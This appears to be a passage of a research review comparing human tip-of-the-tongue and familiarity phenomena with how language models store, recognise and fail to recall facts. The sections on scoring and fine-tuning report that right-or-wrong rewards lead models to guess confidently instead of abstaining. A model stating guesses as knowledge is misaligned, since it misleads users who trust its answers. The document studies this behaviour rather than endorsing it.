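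Models could usually recognize the words they had failed to produce. Xia and colleagues counted a word as recognized if the model chose it in at least three of four orderings of the options, and as unrecognized if the model chose it in at most one. Recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

A model can pass such a test by choosing the option that best fits the definition. To see how often models do this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with another real word that roughly fitted the definition but was not an acceptable answer. Four of the models consistently chose this decoy for 28% to 41% of the definitions. When the right word was available, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so guessing doesn't explain all of their correct answers, but it could explain a good part of them.

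The first-letter test avoids this problem because it offers no options. Xia and colleagues gave the models the first letter of each English word they had failed to produce, or the first character of each Chinese word. They compared the results with 20 more attempts without a cue, since a word that doesn't appear in 21 attempts may still turn up in the next 20. The models produced the following shares of the missing words:

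| Cue | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |

The correct cue therefore added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Initials also helped participants in Hanley and Cowell's experiment name celebrities.

Given the first letter as a cue, models also produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize, compared with 63% of those they had recognized. Failing the multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a word is missing from the model. Asking for step-by-step thinking, without any hint about the word's form, raised success by 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese, compared with the same number of ordinary attempts.

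### Retrieval or a narrower search

Giving a model the first letter of a word might help it retrieve the word, or might only shorten the list of words that could fit. Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving models the first letters of invented words. The models produced the invented word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were not assembling arbitrary strings from the letter and the definition.

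That result doesn't show retrieval, because the prompt asked for a real word. A model searching through real words for one that fits would never produce an invented one either. The drop after a wrong letter is equally ambiguous, because a wrong letter excludes the right answer however the model looks for it.

Decoys provide a better test. If the first letter only narrows a search, a model given a decoy's first letter should produce the decoy as often as it produces the right word when given that word's first letter, provided both words fit the definition equally well. In English, models produced the right word in 62% of cases and the decoy in 33%. This difference of 29 percentage points is imprecise because it comes from only 44 definitions (95% confidence interval 8 to 48 points). In Chinese, the rates were almost the same (32% and 31%). The English result suggests that the model links the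 definition to the right word more strongly than the word's fit alone would explain.

Whether a model retrieves an answer or searches for one that fits the cue matters less for vocabulary than for facts about people. A model that searches must still know the word "unilateralism" and roughly what it means. But if a question asks where a sprinter was born and the cue is "R", a model could correctly answer "Rome" without ever having learned the sprinter's birthplace.

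Xia and colleagues also tried the first-letter test on 300 items that were not vocabulary: world capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. The correct cue brought out only 2.0% of the answers that models had recognized but failed to produce, compared with 1.3% for a wrong cue. Most of the failures may have been in arithmetic, since each model failed on about 100 items and 90 of the 300 items were multiplication problems. Xia and colleagues do not break the failures down by type, so cues might still help with facts.

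### Supplying the first token of an answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used ordinary factual questions and found a much larger effect. They tested 16 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They started each answer with the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. Their main results leave out one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

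On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in 13 of the 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong without the cue, which corrected 46% of those errors but made 5.5% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose in all seven languages that Sok and colleagues tested. The gains were smaller in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and so reveals less of the answer.

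The first token is a natural place for an error to arise, because the model has to continue from it. In every model, uncertainty at this token predicted whether the whole answer was correct, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.85. For Llama 3.1 8B, giving the first token alone as a cue corrected more errors than the additional errors corrected by all the longer cues.

Starting an answer for the model helps only if the cue is correct. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. In tests on two Llama models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. But a correct cue also gives away part of the answer. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris.

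### Recognizing the right start

Sok and colleagues designed a control to test whether models respond to more than this information. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates and paired those that called for the same type of answer, such as a location. They tried each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. For example, if the answers to two questions about Olympic host cities were Paris and London, the model would continue from "P" and from "L" on both questions.

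The main analysis used pairs of questions for which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand. Each token was right for one question in the pair and wrong for the other. This cancels out any peculiarity of the token itself, such as being a fragment that nearly always leads to the same name.

If a cue only gives information about how the answer begins, the model should continue as confidently from the wrong token as from the right one. Sok and colleagues measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation, which is lower when the model puts most of its probability on one next token.

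Starting an answer with the right token changed the models' answers about as often as starting it with the wrong one, so a changed answer is not a sign of recognition. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed 74% of its answers after the right token and 78% after the wrong one. But the four models tested were more confident in their continuation of the right token on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would be 50%. Choosing the more confident continuation gave between about a third and two-thirds of the improvement that supplying the right token gave.

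This is modest evidence of recognition. On at least a third of the questions, the wrong start led to the more confident continuation. A preference for the right start also doesn't require a fully stored fact. A weak association between the 1900 Olympics and Paris could be enough to make the model continue more confidently from "Paris" than from "London", even if it could never have produced "Paris" by itself.

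A comparison with reasoning further supports the idea that the models had stored the answers they failed to recall. Sok and colleagues let two Llama models reason about each question 16 times without the first-token cue. The 8B model reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue and the reasoning therefore tend to recover the same answers, although some successes in 16 attempts could be lucky guesses.

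Models are much worse at finding the right start to an answer than at continuing from it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 possible characters and choose the continuation it scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one continuation was correct, but the model usually gave a higher score to its own wrong answer. Unlike a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who typically rejects wrong words and keeps searching, the model settles on a wrong answer.

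### Models' predictions of their own knowledge

If a model could identify which answers it had stored but failed to recall, it could keep searching for those and decline to answer the other questions. Research on whether models can assess their own knowledge goes back at least to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer questions and then measured the probability it assigned to each answer being true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Both methods worked fairly well in larger models, but the predictions made before answering were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

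Xia and colleagues asked their models for the kind of report that Brown and McNeill had collected from people. A model could give the word, reply that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or reply that it didn't know it. Given the definition of unilateralism, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" again instead of choosing either of the last two options. When the experimenters rejected that answer and asked about its state, it replied that it didn't know the word, although it had recognized the word every time.

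In general, tip-of-the-tongue reports did not distinguish the words a model could recognize from those it could not. When the experimenters asked after rejecting a wrong answer, the odds ratio for a report on recognized versus unrecognized words was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no relationship. How often a model made these reports depended more on its developer than on what it could recognize. In a wider comparison of 14 models on the English definitions, Gemma 3 27B made 4 reports and Mistral 7B made 1,468.

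Before any attempt, the models also rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick the word out of four options. Xia and colleagues compared this rating with several measures that don't rely on a stated judgment. The AUROC values show how well each one predicted whether the model would produce the word:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognize the word | 0.52–0.70 |
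| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.58–0.72 |
| Disagreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability that its own answer is true | 0.72–0.84 |

The last measure is the one from Kadavath and colleagues. That measure and the disagreement among samples have an advantage because they use answers the model has already given. But the probe and the probability of "Yes" are available before the model answers, and they still did better than the stated rating.

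Even the better measures may not reflect self-knowledge. For each word, the failure rate of the other five models predicted whether a given model would fail, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, higher than any probe's. As with other probes, much of what this one detects may be how difficult a word is for models in general.

Among the words that models failed to recall, no measure reliably separated those they recognized from those they didn't. The stated rating had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.56, compared with roughly 0.65 for the students tested by Nelson and colleagues, though the materials were different. The English tests included only 18 to 41 unrecognized words per model, so they could have missed a weak signal.

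Some systems nevertheless rely on a stated feeling of knowing. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) has a model give a score from 0 to 1 before it starts on a problem. The instructions forbid calculation and give "I recognize this type of problem" as an example reason. That reason is a judgment about the question, so the score is closer to Reder and Ritter's cue familiarity than to a check on whether an answer is in memory.

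Judgments of learning are a related measure, in which people predict how well they will remember something they have just studied. In 2025 the psychologists Markus Huff and Elanur Ulakci compared these judgments from people and GPT models. People's judgments predicted their later memory for sentences, but the models' judgments did not predict it as well. Because the models were predicting what people would remember, the result provides little evidence about whether models can judge their own stored knowledge.

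### Facts out of reach and facts never learned

The three cueing studies mainly concern knowledge that is available but hard to access. Xia and colleagues come closest to a human tip-of-the-tongue state, because their models start from a meaning and lack the word. But they removed proper names from their definitions, and answering a question about a familiar name requires going from the name to a fact. Sok and colleagues' questions do include people and places, but they provide evidence of inaccessible knowledge only for the errors that a cue corrects. The remaining errors, more than half in every model, could involve facts the model never learned or facts that need a stronger cue.

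Only Calderon and colleagues estimate how many facts were never stored. They didn't measure how familiar the names were to the models, but page views are a rough proxy. For the most-viewed fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro had not stored 0.5% of the facts and had stored but failed to directly recall about 15%. Failures of recall therefore made up about 97% of its failures on these pages, compared with about 86% for the least-viewed fifth. Accounting for guessing on the passage tests would lower both shares. Even so, when a model of this size gives a false answer about a fact in a famous person's Wikipedia entry, it is more likely to have stored the fact and failed to recall it than never to have stored it.

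The small models Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, had not stored 57% and 86% of the facts, respectively. Researchers found the known-entity features largely in models of similar size, such as Gemma 2 2B. In such a model, a name may often activate the feature even though the model never stored the fact in question, and no cue or reasoning could then retrieve it. Reasoning may still produce a plausible answer, but Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on answers worked out without a stored fact could encourage hallucination.

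Their results don't show whether models decline to answer more often when they have nothing stored. The prompts asked for only a short answer, and fewer than 5% of the responses were partly right, unattempted or impossible to grade.

None of the three studies recorded the activity of a known-entity feature. An experiment could add this measurement by collecting a model's false answers about names that strongly activate the feature, then giving the model the passage test for each fact it got wrong. If the model completed most of the passages, and a control ruled out lucky guesses, most of its false answers would be failures to recall facts it had stored. If it completed few of them, the feature would be marking names as known when the model had never stored the facts in question.

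## How training produces name recognition, recall and guessing

A model can recognize a name but lack a fact about the person or thing it refers to, partly because recognition usually takes less training than recall. In experiments that control the training data, models can usually distinguish a sentence or fact they were trained on from a new one before they can reproduce it, and they lose the ability to reproduce it sooner. Whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks a fact depends largely on what its developers reward.

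### Recognition before recall

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) tested this order with 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' original training data. Orhan trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on the sentences one to three times. To test recognition, Orhan compared a model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, on a studied sentence and a new one. A lower loss on the studied sentence counted as recognition. To test recall, Orhan gave the model the first half of a sentence and had it write the rest.

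After a single exposure, almost all the models recognized the studied sentences very accurately, even when a new sentence differed from a studied one only by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". None came close to perfect recall at that point, but the best models recalled the sentences well after two exposures, and most were nearly perfect after three.

Orhan then trained one of the models, GPT-J, on unrelated news sentences. Recall of the original sentences fell steeply over about the first 10 updates to the model's weights and more slowly after that, while recognition declined much less. The gap was widest for sequences of random words. After about 10 updates, the model continued them no better than chance, but it could still tell them from random sequences it had not been trained on.

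Some of this difference arises because the recall test is much harder. A slightly lower loss is enough for recognition, but recall requires a whole run of correct tokens. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of 15 tokens right would reproduce all 15 only about 21% of the time. The result is still relevant because recognizing a name is easier than giving a birthplace for the same reason, as the comparison with Bogacz and colleagues' networks showed.

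In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a nonexistent disease. These were closer to facts about named things than Orhan's sentences were. They fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text after pretraining, the main stage.) They repeatedly asked each model to produce the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. In all four model families, models could judge answers correctly before they could produce them, and at some points they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers again collapsed before the ability to judge them.

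Davidson and colleagues also rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Their judgments may therefore have depended partly on whether they had processed the pairing before, much as people in the false fame experiments relied on having seen a name before.

The order also seems to hold in a large commercial model. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it had known half of the scores and judged the rest by tossing a coin, both figures would have been 75%. It seems to have had some information about scores it couldn't produce, although some of the wrong scores may have been easy to reject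 because they were implausible.

Fine-tuning on short, clear sentences differs from pretraining, where a fact may come up in passing in a long document. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, most of them from pretraining. They tested each fact in six ways, including open questions, multiple choice and judging statements. In 47.9% of testable cases, a model that already gave a fact in one format failed to give it in another by the expected time, even though it could generally handle that format. Facts that a model had learned to produce usually carried over to the other formats, but the reverse was not true. Like people, models seem to recognize the facts they can recall, along with some they can't.

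These studies tested whether models recognized sentences or facts. None tracked a known-entity feature through training, so the claim that models recognize names before they learn facts about the entities they refer to is an inference from similar cases.

### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model can also learn a fact in training but fail to recall it when asked some questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one copy had learned other capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogues, while the other had learned them only as statements.

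Both copies could complete the statement for more than 99% of the new countries they were tested on. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied practice gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other copy never did. Four times as much training on the new facts made no difference. But when Jang and colleagues replaced the failing copy's vector just before the answer with the one the statement produced, its accuracy rose from 0% to 96%.

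In Tulving's terms, the capitals were available but inaccessible from the list entry. This evidence is stronger than that from the cueing studies with real facts, because a model can't guess the capital of an invented country. It also shows that a model can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned thoroughly. Retrieval practice helped even when the content was false. A copy that had earlier learned wrong capitals in a different format retrieved 64% of the new capitals from the list entry.

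### When errors about new people appear

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, typically 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. A model could not work out any attribute from the others, so it could predict one only by learning it.

The models learned in three stages. They first quickly learned how common each attribute value was, such as how often each birthplace occurred. Their performance then stopped improving for a long period, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to link particular people to their attributes only after this plateau.

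During the plateau, the models developed the attention that carries facts from a name to the answer. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving a model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposing them on a new model from the start of its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began learning facts immediately. The attention that gathers the parts of a name had appeared much earlier, within a few hundred training steps. Models therefore learned to process names as units well before they learned facts about individuals, though this early step doesn't distinguish names they have processed before from new ones.

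Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model with no information about a person should give each one a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. If it instead gives 60% to one city and divides the rest equally, that city will nearly always be wrong, and the average loss rises to about 6.2. A loss above the level expected with no information therefore indicates unjustified confidence.

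The models' loss on new people rose above that level just after the plateau, as they began to learn facts about the people in the training data. Before then, they had weighted their guesses by how common each value was. Once they could retrieve facts from names, they apparently applied the same process to names they had learned nothing about. Confident errors therefore don't require a familiar name. The models were still less confident about new people than about people they had trained on, so their confidence could still help tell the two groups apart.

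When the models were fine-tuned on new people, they lost much of their knowledge about the original people within a few hundred steps, while learning very little about the new ones. Their attention patterns hardly changed, and Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the loss in a simple network with no attention. This suggests that a model can keep the process for retrieving facts after further training has damaged the stored facts.

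Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, report that very early in training, models also develop an internal sign of whether they will recall a particular fact. This matters for partly known names, which are common. Gemma 2 2B could recall some attributes but not others for about half of the 3,669 people, places and works tested. A probe distinguished the facts the model could recall from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.90. But the comparison included only facts for which the words of the right answer were mostly among the model's 500 most likely tokens or mostly in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. Facts that a model narrowly fails to recall would be harder to detect.

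### How many times a model has to read a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed that language models are more likely to recall a fact that appears more often in their training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with 10,000. They then trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing these documents lowered accuracy most on questions that originally had many of them, so the link is probably causal.

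They also counted only the documents that mentioned the subject of the question. This count generally correlated with accuracy too, because famous people also have more facts written about them. But when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count no longer predicted whether the model was right. If someone appears in 5,000 documents and only three give a birthplace, a model has many chances to learn the name but very few to learn the birthplace, so training can make the name familiar without teaching the model where the person was born.

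*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) gives a better estimate of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. It inserted biographies into ordinary web text and found that models rarely learned facts they had read eight times or fewer, and that recall developed between about 10 and 100 exposures. Orhan's models needed only three, but Orhan chose training settings that maximized memory and tested the models immediately, on the exact sentences they had studied. In pretraining, a model reads a lot of other text between mentions of a fact, and the wording changes.

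Recall depends on more than frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicted recall from early in the training of an OLMo model. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked every mention of people and things in a model's training data, found that frequency alone did not explain which facts the model learned and forgot. The model did better when documents mentioned both the subject and the answer explicitly instead of using, for example, a pronoun or description.

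Larger models need fewer exposures. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored from 0 to 1 how well each reference matched a real publication. Across 16 models, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in the number of works was associated with a gain of about 0.08, and a tenfold increase in model size within the Llama family with a gain of about 0.22. The effect of the number of works could be partly an artifact, since a broad topic lets a model choose the references it recalls best.

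### Why a model trained on text makes errors

Exposure helps explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that later training rewards guessing. They don't mention familiarity in either part of the argument.

The pretraining argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Suppose a model trains on statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, there is then about a 20% chance that the next statement is about someone whose birthday has not appeared at all. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often missing ones will come up. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state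 birthdays for people whose birthdays are missing about as often as the text does, and it will nearly always be wrong because it has no information about the dates.

For a model trained on $N$ examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. With $s = 0.20$, 364 wrong dates for each person, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the error rate is at least 18%.

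The bound allows a lower error rate when its last term, $\delta$, is large. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because it would imitate the text poorly. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, so the bound applies mainly to models that have had no further training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in simulations and found that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples increased $\delta$ and in some cases halved the rate of false statements, as the bound allows.

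*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no separate notion of truth, so a true statement that could not occur in the source documents would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors.

The bound is based on counts of facts, not people, so an obscure detail about a celebrity that never appears in training adds to the error rate just as a stranger's birthday does. The theory therefore predicts errors about both familiar and unfamiliar names.

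### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer.

They propose announcing a penalty for errors in the instructions, which would give models the same kind of choice as Koriat and Goldsmith's students. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $L$ for an error, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. Without a penalty this is simply $p$, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is $4p - 3$, which is positive only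 when $p$ is above 0.75:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The general penalty for a threshold $t$ is $t/(1-t)$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best strategy, but they don't measure how much such scoring has affected any released model. They do give an example that looks like pure guessing. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that had stored a single false date would probably have repeated it.

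### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say when unsure

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewards directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They called a question unfamiliar if the model tended to get it wrong before fine-tuning, so a question about a celebrity could count as unfamiliar even if the model had seen the name many times.

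They hypothesized that a model can't learn the right answers to such questions from a little fine-tuning, so it learns what kind of reply usually goes with them and gives that kind of reply whenever it is unsure. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, the fine-tuning data included multiple-choice questions, and the correct option for the unfamiliar ones was always B or C. On new questions, the model's choices moved toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

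Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the model on open trivia questions. They trained the first to give the correct answer to every question, including those it couldn't already answer, and it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. They trained the second to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. They trained the third on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but assigned them to random questions. It also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

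They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so an answer with probability $p$ of being correct had an expected score of $5p - 3$. When abstaining also scored −3, answering could never score lower, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if $p$ was above 60%, and the model increasingly said that it didn't know. Changing the score for abstaining was enough to turn guesses into abstentions, without teaching the model any new facts.

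### Abstention in released models

Smith and colleagues made 912 requests for references across 38 models and model settings, and received one refusal, from GPT-5 Nano. Their prompt required a list with no commentary, which discouraged replies such as "I don't know enough." The result therefore doesn't show how often models refuse in ordinary use.

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most of Davidson and colleagues' requests for sports scores and other figures that get little coverage, and its accuracy on these questions was close to zero. The researchers think OpenAI probably trained it to decline. But it didn't abstain in the same way when they proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. Brzezinka asked open models about 42 invented athletes, five times each. Gemma-4-12B declined every time for 24 of them, while the Bielik models almost never declined.

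These results come from the first seven months of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. They also don't measure how often models abstain in general. That would require questions a model can't answer, a prompt that allows it to say so, and separate counts of abstentions and false answers. GPT-5.4 was 50% accurate on basketball scores, for example, but its other replies could include both false answers and abstentions.

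### Rewards and familiarity together

If a model always answers, rewards and the lack of examples of abstention are enough to explain why it guesses. A model that sometimes abstains also needs a way to tell which questions to decline. Kang and colleagues' random "I don't know" replies taught a model to abstain, but not when to do so. Steering experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that signals for known and unknown names can provide part of that information. Explaining these models' guesses therefore requires both rewards and familiarity. Rewards influence how much evidence a model needs before it answers, and a name's familiarity can count as evidence even when the model lacks the fact.

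The accounts differ on how much a penalty for errors would help. If guessing for reward caused most false answers, a penalty should reduce them for familiar and unfamiliar names alike. If models mistake familiarity for knowledge, a penalty should work well for unfamiliar names but leave many errors about familiar ones. Cheang and colleagues' attempt to train a model to abstain points toward the second account, since it worked much better for guesses than for false associations with the person named. But they trained the model on examples rather than with a penalty. A better test would be to train copies of one model with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and compare their false answers about familiar and unfamiliar names for facts the model had never stored.

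## Objections to the comparison with human memory

### No episode to return to

Strictly speaking, a language model never recollects anything from its training, because recollection means retrieving details of an earlier encounter. Training changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of text and keeps no dated record of its contents. The weights may retain some trace of when the model was trained on a text, but a model that correctly gives a sprinter's birthplace still isn't remembering the article that mentioned it. "Familiarity without recollection" would therefore describe a model's right answers as well as its false ones, so it could not explain the difference between them.

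The best reply is to compare models with people trying to recall general knowledge. People can retain facts, even about themselves, without remembering episodes. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes RM, a girl with amnesia who knew her life story in detail but had no experience of remembering any of it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients with damage to both hippocampi know their home address and the name of their school but can't vividly describe a single moment of their past. ME lacked facts rather than episodes, which makes familiar-only responses the closer match.

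This reply limits which human evidence applies to models. Estimates of $R$, Jon's recognition scores and the brain potentials mostly concern memory for a recent encounter, so they have no direct counterpart in what a model learned from training. The studies of ME, of Joubert's patients and of the feeling of knowing for general-knowledge questions do have such a counterpart.

People also differ from models in being able to discount a name's familiarity when they remember reading it on a list. A model can't do this because it can't recall where in its training data the name appeared.

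Within one conversation, models do have something closer to a memory of their own past. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) made Anthropic's Claude models reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to a model's activity before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier activity, which is available only during the conversation.

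### One strength with two thresholds

John Dunn and Larry Squire explain "remember" and "know" responses with a single memory strength and two criteria. A similar account could explain much of the evidence from models. Suppose each name has one strength inside a model. These strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and more training raises their average. The known-entity signal is active when a name's strength is above 0, and the model recalls a fact about the person only when it is above 2.

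| Average strength | Signal active | Fact recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% |

With an average strength of 1, 68% of names activate the signal although the model can't recall the fact, and the model never recalls a fact when the name doesn't activate the signal. Psychologists call this a single dissociation. A single strength is enough to produce it, because recall is the harder test. Forgetting can look selective for the same reason. When the average strength falls from 3 to 2, recall drops by 34 percentage points, but the share of names that activate the signal drops by only 2. Orhan found that language models lose recall before recognition, as did Davidson and colleagues, and a single strength could produce that result too.

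A double dissociation is harder to explain with a single strength. It requires one intervention that weakens the signal but not recall, and another that weakens recall but not the signal. Both interventions must start from the same levels, because lowering a single strength can mainly weaken either the signal or recall, depending on where it starts. Lowering the average strength from 0 to −1 would cut the signal from 50% to 16% and hardly affect recall, which is already close to zero. Lowering it from 3 to 2 would mainly reduce recall.

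State-trace analysis avoids this problem by plotting one measure against the other across many conditions. If both measures depend on one strength, every condition falls on a single rising curve, wherever the thresholds are. The four rows of the table fall on such a curve. Two conditions that the measures put in opposite orders would be evidence against a single strength.

Document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues could be used to choose two groups of names to compare. Each name in the first group would appear in thousands of documents, only a few of which give the person's birthplace. Each name in the second would appear in a few hundred documents, nearly all of which give it. If the recognition signal were active for 98% of the first group and 84% of the second, but the model recalled 16% of the first group's birthplaces and 50% of the second's, a single memory strength could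 not explain both differences. This result would show that at least two quantities vary, but not that the model has two separate mechanisms, because one network could store both a name and its links to facts in the same weights.

The steering and probing studies of known-entity features include no such plot. Their results could fit a more flexible one-process account, in which each fact has its own strength and the known-entity signal is roughly the sum of these strengths. Ferrando and colleagues selected their feature because it tracked whether a model could answer questions about a name, and such a sum would track this too.

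There is some evidence that language models recognize names and retrieve facts about people through separate mechanisms. Lindsey notes that these mechanisms appear to work separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Gemma 2, however, adding the unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention that retrieves facts, so the two aren't independent there. Known-entity features show that a model can recognize a name without recalling a fact, but they don't yet establish that recognition and recall are separate processes.

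### A difference in memory or in the decision to speak

People who find someone familiar but can't place them usually say so, while many language models answer anyway. One explanation is that models retrieve something false where people retrieve nothing. Another is that neither retrieves anything useful, but only the models guess.

For names a model knows nothing about, the decision whether to answer seems to explain most of the difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed Michael Batkin's sport when completing a sentence but not when answering a user, although its stored knowledge was the same. Kang and colleagues' experiments with rewards also suggest this.

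People also guess when they have to, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did when they couldn't skip questions. Comparing people who can skip questions with models told to answer in one sentence therefore exaggerates the difference.

The decision to answer rather than decline explains errors less well when the name is familiar and the model has a false association with it. After Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline, it was no more likely to decline questions that had produced such errors than questions it had answered correctly. The model evidently retrieved something that resembled a correct answer, so making it more cautious in general would also have made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

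A fair comparison would ask people and models the same questions about names they find familiar, once allowing them to pass and once requiring an answer. If their wrong answers were similar when they had to answer, the main difference would be how willing they are to answer. But if, for example, people guessed cities at random while models chose cities associated with the person, they would also differ in what they retrieve.

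### What a model's report is worth

People experience a feeling of knowing and can describe it, but no experiment shows that a known-entity feature, which is a pattern of activity in a network, comes with any feeling. The comparison can still hold for what the feeling does, such as predicting whether a person will recognize an answer. Psychologists learn about the feeling from people's reports, so it matters whether a model's reports about itself depend on the states they describe.

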